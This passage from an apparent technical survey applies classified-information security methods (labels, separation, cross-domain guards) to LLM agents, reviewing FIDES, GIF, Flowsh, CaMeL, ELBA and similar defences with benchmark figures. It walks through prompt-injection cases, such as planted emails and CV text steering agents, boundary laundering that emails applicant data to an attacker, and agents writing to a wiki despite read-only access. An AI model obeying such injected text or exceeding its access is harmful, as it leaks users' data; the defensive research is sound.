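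The computer scientist John McLean challenged the Bell–LaPadula model with an imaginary machine called System Z. It obeys both of the model's rules, but any user can ask the administrator to lower any file's label temporarily, so in effect everyone can read everything. Bell objected that changing a label was not a valid operation in the model. McLean replied that the model did not state this restriction. Theorists settled the matter by adding a "tranquility" property. Its strong form forbids any label change while the system runs, while its weak form forbids only changes that violate a stated policy. Designers of real systems usually choose the weak form, because a high water mark requires labels that can change. But someone must then specify when a label may be lowered, which the two original rules do not cover.

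### What a language model does to labels

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often show what a result depends on. If a line of code copies only the appointment time into a message, the message can take the appointment time's label. A language model has no such line to inspect, and anything in its context may affect its output. The safe assumption is therefore that each output carries the join of the labels of everything in the context.

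Suppose the coordinator has read all four items in the hospital's table. The join of their labels leaves the coordinator as the only permitted reader. If it writes "Tuesday at ten" to the clinic's agent, the software has to block the message, even though the clinic is entitled to the appointment time, because the words came from a model that had also read the diagnosis. The coordinator can't send the account number to the billing agent either. Once it reads the clinic's confirmation, its context also becomes untrusted. An agent can reach the high water mark when it first reads a patient's record, while an analyst's program might take a working day to reach it.

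Human analysts pose the same problem in principle, since they too write Secret reports while knowing Top Secret material. Agencies allow this because they treat analysts as trusted subjects, after vetting and training them and warning them that leaks can lead to prison. Giving a language model the same exemption would mean relying on the model not to leak, and the labels were supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

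### FIDES, step by step

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, puts these rules around an agent. Its labels have two parts, trusted or untrusted for integrity and a list of readers for confidentiality. The software works in a loop:

1. **It labels what comes in.** Code wrapped around each tool attaches labels to the results, field by field if necessary. An email's subject and body might be untrusted while its timestamp is trusted. By default, the developer's instructions and the user's request count as trusted and public.
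2. **It updates the context's label.** When a new message enters the model's context, the context takes the join of its old label and the message's.
3. **It labels what the model writes.** A request for a tool call inherits the label of everything the model had in front of it.
4. **It checks the call before making it.** A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the request and its contents are trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Designers can require either condition or both, depending on the tool.
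5. **It labels the result** with the join of the call's label and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read, and returns to step 2.

No language model takes part in the check. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Even if this email completely fools the model, the software doesn't let the agent send anything to an outside address, because the email has made the context untrusted.

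The design described so far applies the high water mark policy to a language model, so it has the same problem of label creep. FIDES therefore adds a way to keep some tool results out of the planning model's context, which prevents them from raising its label.

The researchers tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each task with every attack from the same setting. An ordinary agent without checks carried out the attacker's goal in 152 of these pairs. With the checks, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES did so in any pair. AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few successes, but on inspection these were calls that the software had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, or altered text that did not affect what the agent did.

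The next table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The drop from the first column to the second is an unusually direct measurement of label creep. With the checks on, the ordinary agent lost more than half of its banking tasks and nearly four-fifths of its Slack tasks, even though there was no attacker. The travel tasks avoided this loss because their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data goes to the wrong reader, which never happened. FIDES recovered part of the loss by keeping untrusted text out of the context. On average, it completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the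 ordinary agent with checks, and about 16 points more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

Both models date from 2024, and some of the failures were simple mistakes, such as mixing up the placeholders for hidden data, which newer models would presumably make less often. Other failures follow from the design. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Integrity rules are meant to prevent exactly that, so a more capable model would fail these tasks too.

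In one odder success, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but FIDES had hidden the untrusted subject lines. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without looking at what the payment was for. This broke no rule, because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision. Integrity labels only track where information came from, so an agent can still make a poor decision using entirely trusted data.

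### What FIDES takes on trust

AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the collection targets it. This is a reasonable way to get a clean baseline, but the labels were correct by construction because the researchers knew where the attacks would arrive. The zero result shows that the system works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often a real hospital would label its data correctly. If a receptionist pastes a patient's email into the staff notes, and the notes count as trusted, any instructions in the email get past the integrity check.

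The design also assumes that the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Trusting the tool descriptions is a large assumption for an organization that buys tools from outside suppliers. Finally, the design assumes that attackers can see the effects of some tool calls but not what passes between the agent and the model.

If a designer requires only the integrity condition, an agent with a trusted context may send confidential data to anyone. Costa and colleagues observe that one can then assume any disclosure is intentional. That may be fair when a user asks the agent to email a confidential file to a colleague, but it is much less convincing when a coordinator carelessly pastes a whole record into a message to the billing agent. Only the reader lists catch the coordinator's mistake. AgentDojo includes attacks but doesn't measure careless over-sharing,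 so these results don't show how well the lists would work against it.

Even with both conditions, the formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows. Along any given path through the program, secret data can't affect what the tools write to places outsiders can see. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from which path the agent took. If the clinic usually hears from the coordinator within the hour and this time hears nothing, it may draw a conclusion from the silence. The model also leaves out timing and the size of network packets. A stronger property, noninterference, would require that secrets have no effect on anything outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that may read secret data, it could use almost no tool with public effects.

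In a team of agents, a label protects a message only while it stays attached and the recipient's software honours it. The hospital could require its own agents to keep and honour labels, but it could not make the clinic's agent keep the label on an appointment once the message had left the hospital.

### Finding out what an output depended on

An output might depend on anything in the context, so it would help to know what it actually depended on. Researchers have tried several ways to find out, each less certain than the full join.

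*Permissive label analysis*, a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that Costa and colleagues describe, first identifies which messages in the context influenced the model's response. It then generates the response again with only those messages in the context, and gives it the join of their labels. In the hospital, the analysis might find that "Tuesday at ten" depended on the clinic's available times and not on the diagnosis. The coordinator's model would write the message again without the diagnosis in its context, and the message could go to the clinic. The second response is of comparable quality, according to Costa and colleagues. Most of the protection remains, because the response can't quote a message that the model no longer has. But the method can't guarantee that the omitted messages had no effect, because the software examines the whole context to decide what to leave out, and that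 decision can itself depend on a secret.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) takes a more ambitious approach and measures influence token by token. It treats the model as a noisy channel and measures how much of a small disturbance at the input an observer could detect at the output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Suppose we add a small random disturbance U to the embeddings of a passage T in the context, and let Y be the next token the model produces. The flow from T is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much Y reveals about U. If the disturbance doesn't affect the output, the flow is zero.

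Computing this exactly for a large model is out of the question, so the researchers replace the model with a simpler channel that behaves in the same way for very small disturbances. The information that this channel carries has a closed formula:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

Here τ is the variance of the disturbance and I is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's internal state shifts when the passage's embeddings shift, W turns that state into scores for possible next tokens, and F describes how sensitive the resulting probabilities are to those scores. M therefore measures how strongly each small change in the passage affects the output. The paper's example is another CV with a planted instruction, this time to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, while the employer's criteria contribute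 27 and the rest of the text contributes 16.

Štorek and colleagues prove, with a proof checked in the language Lean, that the true flow never exceeds this score by more than an error that vanishes faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The theorem covers only tiny changes to the embeddings around one particular prompt, so it gives no guarantee for a change as large as replacing "arthritis" with "cancer". When the model is almost certain of its next token, F is close to zero, and so is the score, even if the passage is the reason for the certainty. The researchers partly avoid this problem by ranking passages against each other, since F shrinks all of their scores together. They also estimate the score from random samples to save computing time, which makes the bound probabilistic.

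The tests measured how well GIF's rankings separated recorded runs in which the agent broke the policy from runs in which it didn't, using six open-weight models and a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GIF was noticeably better at detecting prompt injection than leaks of private information. For prompt injection, its average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 on AgentDojo and from 0.84 to 0.92 on a second collection, depending on how many top-ranked tokens the researchers counted. For leaks, on a collection called AgentDAM, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. An older method based on the model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier tokens, scored much lower on leaks, at 0.54 to 0.57.

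Ranking passages by influence doesn't settle whether to allow an action, because the task may require private information. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the most influential passages to a second language model, which allows or denies the action. This judge did about as well with one to three highlighted passages as with the full record of the run, scoring between 0.97 and 1.22 times as high. With a single passage, it read only about a third as much text on the two prompt-injection collections. But the final decision again depends on a language model, and the passages it judges may well include the attacker's words. The labels themselves come from rules of thumb. GIF thus replaces the firm refusal of a FIDES check with a well-founded estimate followed by a language model's judgment. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need access to the agent's own model. A small model with 0.6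 billion parameters could stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss in detection.

### Flowsh: labels for what a command touches

The most recent attempt to make labeling more precise focuses on the tools and leaves the model unchanged. Many agents work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A single command can open hundreds of files and contact several websites, and software can't reliably predict which ones. A cautious system therefore has to label all shell output as untrusted and confidential, so the shell, an agent's most useful tool, is also the one that causes label creep fastest.

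*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), from a group that overlaps with the one behind FIDES, describes software that monitors each command as it runs. The software, Flowsh, confines the command to a closed environment, records the files it opens and the sites it contacts, and joins only their labels with the context's. It checks each network request before sending it, because it can't recall a request once sent. It holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies them only if the policy allows. Flowsh treats even fetching a web page as sending data, since the address may carry a message. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI agents that wrote to a public wiki despite having read-only web access.

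Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so they survive when the agent's context is wiped. If the coordinator saves a diagnosis in a note, the label is still there the next morning. Flowsh checks what a command changes or sends, so the billing agent could still read the note unless it was on a separate list of forbidden files. But everything the billing agent wrote afterwards would carry the note's label.

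Kim and colleagues ran their tests with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks and the 89 shell tasks of Terminal-Bench, repeating each task three times. They assumed that an attacker had full control of the model's output once it had read a malicious text. With no human available to approve exceptions, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached a model. It completed 58.8% of runs on the office and programming tasks and 61.8% on Terminal-Bench. The cautious system that labels all shell output alike also stopped every attack, but completed only 35.3% and 21.3%. An unrestricted shell completed 94.1% and 77.9%, but every attack on it succeeded.

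Tracking labels for each command thus allows a good deal of work that coarser labeling would block, though Flowsh still over-labels. If a command opens a confidential file and uses none of it, all of the command's output becomes confidential, including any file it wrote before opening the confidential one. These errors are on the safe side. However, the policy that the researchers chose for the tests does not guarantee confidentiality. It permits a network request if the context is trusted *or* the destination is a permitted reader, so an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send confidential data anywhere.

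Flowsh's results depended heavily on that "or". It completed all 15 runs on tasks with confidential but trusted data, and 6 of 27 on tasks that mixed confidential with untrusted data, where the exemption no longer applied. Most of the hospital coordinator's work would fall in the second group, because it handles diagnoses and reads messages from outside clinics. In the first group, the policy would let it send those diagnoses to the wrong place by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that removing the exemption would catch such mistakes too, but would probably cause more interruptions and leave more work unfinished. They kept the exemption in their evaluation.

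## Separation: keeping sensitive material away from the agent that acts

Labels let one machine or agent hold material at several sensitivity levels, provided that software checks every transfer. Separation makes most of those checks unnecessary by keeping the material in different places, so that a program at one level has no route to data at another. Most classified work now depends on separation, and engineers have begun to build agents the same way.

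### Why one machine became several networks

Until the early 1990s, an office with classified work had to pay for either a dedicated computer or one with a multilevel operating system. When the price of computing fell sharply, offices bought ordinary desktop machines, connected them, and ran the whole network at the highest level they handled, an arrangement known as system high. A machine that holds only Secret material can run standard software because it doesn't need to distinguish between files by sensitivity.

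This reduced the burden on software but required more hardware and more work from users. Most staff also had unclassified work, so many needed two or more computers, each on its own cabling. An officer writing a Secret report couldn't paste in a paragraph from an unclassified file until someone had copied the file to the Secret network. Someone also had to copy it to every other network where it might be useful. The National Security Agency tried letting one computer serve several networks in turn, with a full wipe in between, but users found this so inconvenient that few offices adopted it.

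Virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share one physical computer, offered a compromise. NetTop, which the agency developed with the company VMware, gave each level its own virtual machine on a single desktop computer. Keeping the levels separate then depends on the software underneath the virtual machines.

The computer scientist John Rushby had proposed in 1981 to make that software as small as possible. His separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and allows only the communication between them that the designer has listed in advance. It doesn't need code for handling documents or users, so it can be small enough to verify thoroughly, which was never practical for a full operating system. Multiple Independent Levels of Security, or MILS, is an architecture built around such a kernel. The partitions may run untrusted software. Information passes between them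 only through small trusted components, such as guards, that check every message, resist tampering and cannot be bypassed. Someone still has to decide what may flow where, but far less code has to be correct to enforce that decision.

### How a flash drive crossed the gap

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Malicious code on the drive loaded itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through both classified and unclassified systems. Tom's Hardware's *Spy's USB Drive Caused Worst US Military Breach* quotes this account, which William Lynn later gave in *Foreign Affairs* while Deputy Secretary of Defense.

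The code was a worm called agent.btz, which copied itself when someone plugged an infected drive into a computer, according to Threatpost. Staff carried it from one network to the other, so it didn't have to break through the separation between them. CHDS, an American school of homeland security, carries a report of a talk in which Lynn said that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". The person with the drive may well have had an ordinary reason, since people on a classified network constantly need unclassified files.

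Accounts differ on how much harm the worm did. Threatpost reported that data went to servers under foreign control. Lynn said only that the worm created a foothold from which data "could be transferred", as quoted in Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*. Some of the troops who had worked to contain the worm doubted his claim that foreign spies had planted it, but the separation failed in the same way whoever wrote the code.

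The clean-up took nearly 14 months, according to the encyclopedia article *2008 malware infection of the United States Department of Defense*. The Pentagon banned removable drives, later lifted the ban, and restricted their use again after Manning's leak. Staff will keep carrying files between separated networks by hand unless there is an approved link that is nearly as convenient.

### One agent for each compartment

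The simplest version for agents copies the separate networks by giving each compartment an agent with its own context, memory and credentials. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a business that starts one subagent per customer, each with access only to that customer's data. A hospital could do the same for patients. The agent that arranges a patient's procedure would have a login that opens only her record, and the operator would delete the agent's memory afterwards. An outsider who hijacked the agent could then get her record but not the rest of the database.

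Agents need separate contexts, memory and credentials. If two agents have separate contexts but share a login, both can fetch the same record. If they share a notes file, they can read each other's notes even with separate logins. Knowledge that every agent needs, such as the clinic's opening hours, has to go to each of them, much as unclassified files had to go to every network.

This still leaves one agent that holds the patient's diagnosis, reads messages from the clinic and can send messages out. A hidden instruction in the clinic's confirmation could cause that agent to disclose the diagnosis. To prevent this, designers have to put a partition inside the agent.

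### The dual-model pattern

The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and has the tools, but never reads text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and stores it in named variables. In the hospital, the coordinator could handle the clinic's reply like this:

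1. The planning model asks the controller to fetch the clinic's latest message and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller does so and tells the planning model only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The planning model asks for the appointment time in $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the message to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
5. The planning model asks the controller to send $VAR2 to the scheduling agent, and the controller inserts the actual text as it sends the message.

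If the clinic's message contains a hidden request for the full patient record, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't fetch or send anything. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's output to the planner only after checking that it is one of a few fixed categories, such as "confirmed" or "declined".

The pattern can also protect secrets. A planner that never reads the diagnosis can't carelessly repeat it in a message. But it could still send the billing agent a variable containing the whole record, and it would be less likely to notice the mistake because it can't see the contents.

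The plain pattern also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the quarantined model's answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which that model drafts a reply to an email and also has the user's private notes. A malicious email makes it quote the notes in the reply, and the planner's next step sends the reply unread, so the attack works without adding any action to the plan. The remedy is to label each value, so that the reply counts as private and the software can refuse to send it.

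Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use. The protection fails if a single bug lets outside text reach the planner, or if a user copies a malicious passage into a request. The second is the same kind of failure as in the flash drive case.

### CaMeL: a plan, an interpreter and tagged variables

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with tags. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of the language Python. For the hospital, the program might look like this:

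```
reply = read_message(sender="clinic")
time = ask_quarantined_model("Find the appointment time", reply, returns=DateTime)
send_message(to="scheduling agent", text=[patient_name, time])
```

A special interpreter runs the program and uses tags to record which variables came from which others. Here, `time` comes from `reply`, so it has the same untrusted source. The tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, also record who may read each value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. The program's second line also requires the answer to be a date and time, so the clinic's message can at most supply a wrong one there.

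CaMeL has less label creep than a system that labels a whole context, because the planner never reads the values and each variable keeps its own tags. FIDES also hides tool results in variables to limit label creep. Dividing the work this way can also protect privacy. Finding a time in a message is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the hospital's own computers could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then see the request but none of the records the tools return.

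### When separated agents write to each other

A team of agents can be insecure even if every member uses CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of its job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

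The database agent and the coordinator kept the planted text in variables, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Every agent had followed its own rules, but the coordinator had carried outside material across a boundary during ordinary work, as the person with the flash drive did.

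Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it is a general problem. If agents can use one tool's result when they write the input for another tool or agent, then for any team of two or more agents with an untrusted tool, there is some request that lets outside text shape an agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables, which keep their tags and which the recipient's planner can't read. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past individual CaMeL agents was a case of boundary laundering.

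The average hides large differences between models. Without protection, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, but 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their results show how well it prevents hijacking, not how well it stops a coordinator from sending the wrong data to the right agent.

### What the fixed plan costs

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and an undefended agent on AgentDojo, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent, and reduced successful attacks from 41.5% to zero. The researchers gave CaMeL's planner fewer attempts than usual to write a working program, and they put the completion rate in the original CaMeL paper at about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result, with 29 of 97 tasks completed and no successful attacks in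 629 attacked runs.

Part of this loss comes from fixing the plan in advance and part from the policies on data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss from the fixed plan alone on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, evidently because better models write plans that anticipate more. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' success by less than one additional point.

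Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, with no attacks. The table shows the number of tasks completed, and the last two columns give the results for their own system, ELBA.

| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
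| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

On this work, the policies cut CaMeL's average from about 15 tasks to 5, a far larger reduction than the fixed plan causes. Slack tasks are hard for CaMeL, as they were for FIDES, because they constantly put one person's text into a message to another. But leaving the policies out is risky. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL when it ran on the model MiMo-v2.5 without policies, and none succeeded with them.

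### Tasks whose next step is in the hidden text

A fixed plan fails when the agent has to read something to know what to do next. Suppose the clinic replies, "Tuesday at ten, provided the patient has stopped her blood thinner". The program shown earlier extracts Tuesday at ten and books it. An ordinary agent would read the condition and check the patient's record.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined were of this kind. In some, only a tool's result showed that another step was needed. In others, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the parent's program continued without accounting for the substitution.

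A planner can prepare for conditions it foresees by writing branches into its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual-model pattern to agents that operate a computer screen. The planner writes the whole plan before the first click. A quarantined model that can see the screen then answers yes-or-no questions, and its answers select the branch. An attacker who controls what is on the screen can still influence which branch the agent takes, but can't add a new one.

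Branching defeats its own purpose if taken far enough. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an AgentDojo task that tells the agent to follow a file's instructions. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the loop could call any tool named in the file. This completed the task but also let an attacker's instructions through in two trials run without policies.

The problem is most extreme in programming tasks. Hu and colleagues tested agents that repair software in response to bug reports, which may contain hidden instructions. An agent that could change the code but couldn't read the report, or anything derived from it, fixed none of the bugs, while an undefended agent fixed 61.2%. Their design, Twin Agent, lets a second agent read the report and send the first agent hints of up to 100 characters at each step. This raised the success rate to 62.5%, and none of the ordinary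 attacks worked. A stronger attack, tailored to the design, succeeded in 4.7% of cases.

Keeping hints short works against prompt injection because strong models seem to resist malicious instructions unless they are long. It would do much less to protect a secret, since a patient's name and diagnosis fit easily into 100 characters.

### Subagents that keep their tools

Zhou and colleagues let the agent that reads outside text keep using tools. In ELBA, an agent acts by writing a program in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it may have, such as writing a file. The software checks the type before running the program and rejects anything the operator hasn't permitted. A program can also start a subagent, but only under the same or tighter restrictions.

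To handle the clinic's message, the coordinator would start a subagent in a sealed computation. When the subagent read the message, its label would drop to the clinic's level of trust under ELBA's low water mark policy. The subagent could notice the condition about the blood thinner and ask the clinic for a later date, but it couldn't change the hospital's records. Its result would return to the coordinator as a closed variable, so the coordinator's label wouldn't change. A quarantined model in Willison's pattern could have read the condition but not acted on it.

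With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, and took about three times as long. All four models resisted the standard attacks even without policies, so the researchers simulated the worst case by removing a subagent's real task whenever it read a planted instruction, leaving it with only the attacker's text. None of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with policies on, while up to 42% did without them. More than half of the ordinary tasks went unfinished with policies on because the policies also forbade some legitimate work.

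### Plans that continue from one request to the next

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps the fixed plan but allows later plans to build on earlier results. In its example, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number, and either could cause harm on Tuesday.

SPA's planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan. Before any tool runs, software checks the confidentiality and integrity labels along every path through the plan. SPA saves each result with its label and shows later planners only the format of the data, why the agent obtained them and what they represent. On Tuesday, the planner can include the invoice in its plan without reading it. When the plan runs, the invoice still has Monday's label, so its account number can't be used in a payment that requires trusted data.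 The same check would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because that comes from an outsider too.

Many legitimate tasks have this problem. With GPT-5.4 nano as the model, the label checks reduced SPA's success on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because they blocked the use of outside data in more trusted actions. Dividing the work into several requests may recover a little of that loss, since the user can read one result before deciding what to ask for next. When Girrens and Wang split each task into two to five requests, success with the checks on rose from 27.8% to 33.0% (counting every task equally). The split also changed the wording of the tasks, which may explain part of the gain.

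The results provide little evidence about delayed attacks, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the researchers turned off the label checks and showed stored values to later planners. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks were a weak test of poisoned memory.

### Memory, caches, logs and weights

Partitions between agents achieve little if the agents share storage. SPA's method protects the contents of shared memory, but file descriptions can also reveal sensitive information. A billing agent that can't open a file labeled "Biopsy result from the cancer clinic" could still infer that the patient may have cancer. A hospital would need a separate index for each compartment as well as separate files.

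Caches and logs are easier to overlook. Some model servers keep the intermediate calculations for text they have already processed, so they can process the same text faster next time. If two compartments share such a cache, one agent may learn from a quick response that another has already submitted the same text. If the operator records every agent's messages in one place, anyone who maintains the logs can read material from all the compartments, much as Teixeira's maintenance account let him read intelligence on JWICS.

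Restricted information can also end up in the model. Organizations often fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own documents. This changes its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Wiping an agent's context doesn't remove what the weights have absorbed. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Permissioned LLMs* that access controls "can completely break down" if a model fine-tuned on separately held data serves people with different permissions. The billing agent might then get information from its model that its login doesn't allow it to access.

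The equivalent of separate networks would be a separate model for each access level, but *DOMBA* points out that each might have too little training data to be useful. Adapters, which are small sets of additional weights attached to a shared model, take fewer resources than separate models. *AC-LoRA* keeps separate adapters for restricted datasets and selects among them based on the question and the user's permissions. An answer that uses several adapters should carry the join of their datasets' labels.

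*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses adapters to control how much a model reveals. A request with the correct token gets the private details, and other requests get an answer with personal data removed or hidden. With the correct token, the model predicts text about as well as one fine-tuned on the raw data. But the token is also a secret, and an agent that keeps it in its context can leak it.

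*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model's internal activity towards what the user may see, without additional training. This is convenient for a model that many people share, but the model can still access the restricted material, so protection depends on the steering working every time. If the material is held only in a separate adapter, the model can't disclose it while that adapter isn't loaded, however persuasive the request.

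## Guards: checking what passes from one domain to another

Separated networks and agents still have to exchange some information, such as the time of an appointment. In classified work, these exchanges should go through a guard, which checks the contents of each message. An ordinary firewall mainly controls which computers may connect and what kinds of traffic they may use. Officials use the term "cross-domain solution" for the whole approved installation, which usually consists of a guard and the links, filters and logs around it.

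### The path of one message

Suppose an officer on a Secret network sends a report of a ship's position to an allied navy, whose network may hold only less sensitive material. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes the controls that such a report should meet. The order varies between designs, but a typical guard works like this:

1. The guard confirms who sent the report, takes it in and ends the sender's connection. It blocks everything by default, so the report continues only if a rule lets this sender write to this destination.
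2. It compares the report with a schema, an exact description of what such a report may contain. A position report might have a ship's number, a latitude, a longitude and a time, each within a set range.
3. It takes the report apart and builds a new one from the permitted elements, leaving out comments, edit histories and concealed code. If one file contains another, the guard unpacks them and treats each separately.
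4. It searches the text for forbidden words and patterns, such as the code name of an operation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2025) require keyword checks on all text that staff export by hand from Secret and Top Secret systems.
5. It finds the report's classification in a field reserved for it and checks that the destination may hold material at that level.
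6. If the rules require it, someone who knows the subject reads the report and approves or rejects it. New Zealand's GCSB (2025), which sets that country's information security rules, allows only "a strictly limited list" of people to do this.
7. The guard opens a new connection on the allied side and sends the rebuilt report.
8. It logs each decision and quarantines any report that failed a check until someone has reviewed it.

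These checks protect the network only if no message can bypass them. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL 2021) describes a guard called X-ARBITOR that uses cryptography to enforce the sequence of filters. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, by the manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, recommends building each filter independently so that one programming error doesn't defeat them all. If a component fails, the guard should stop traffic until someone repairs the component.

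### One-way links

Messages sent up to a more sensitive network carry different risks from messages sent down from it. An upward message reveals nothing to anyone without a clearance, but it may contain malicious code, so the guard scans it for known viruses, may run it in a sealed environment to see what it does, and converts it into another format where possible. A downward message may contain secrets, so the guard mainly checks labels, searches for forbidden words and seeks human approval. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls downward leakage the primary risk, but notes that systems whose data must stay accurate and available also need protection from what flows in.

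A data diode is hardware that carries data in only one direction, typically with a light source at one end of a fiber and a detector at the other. The sender gets no acknowledgment, so the guard has to convert the traffic into a form that doesn't need one. A diode doesn't inspect anything, so a malicious file can travel up through it, but the malicious code can't send anything back by the same route.

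Exchanging data in both directions requires two diodes, each with its own filters. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), another manufacturer's guide, recommends this arrangement, with separate hardware for imports and exports. However, the second diode again lets data leave the higher domain, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists attackers who send malware into that domain to extract secrets as one of the main threats.

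### What governments require

The US National Security Agency sets its requirements for cross-domain solutions in a program called Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* says the program covers all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and all those for sale abroad. According to Green Hills Software, a supplier, the first version dates from 2018, and a presidential memorandum of January 2022 required agencies to report their progress and any funding shortfalls.

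The detailed requirements are on restricted government networks, but the approval process is public. According to Adam's (2024) Pentagon briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, the agency updates the requirements every year to cover new threats and newly found flaws. American agencies may deploy only systems on an approved list. A laboratory tests each system and every later change to it, testers examine it again on site, and officials renew its accreditation annually. A new system takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, so Adam advises agencies to buy an existing one and write new rules for it if they can.

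Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) originally published 13 principles for cross domain security, each describing a defence against one type of attack. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists them, including protection against malicious content, protection against unauthorized export, logging and patching. In May 2026 the centre published *Cross domain approach and architecture*, which rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. It recommends that designers start from the data flows their organization needs. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the new approach largely replaces the old principles and treats protection as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data as it moves. It also covers exchanges with services that run in other environments.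 The new approach suits a team of agents better than a single appliance does, because information leaves the hospital's agents at many points.

### Radiant Mercury

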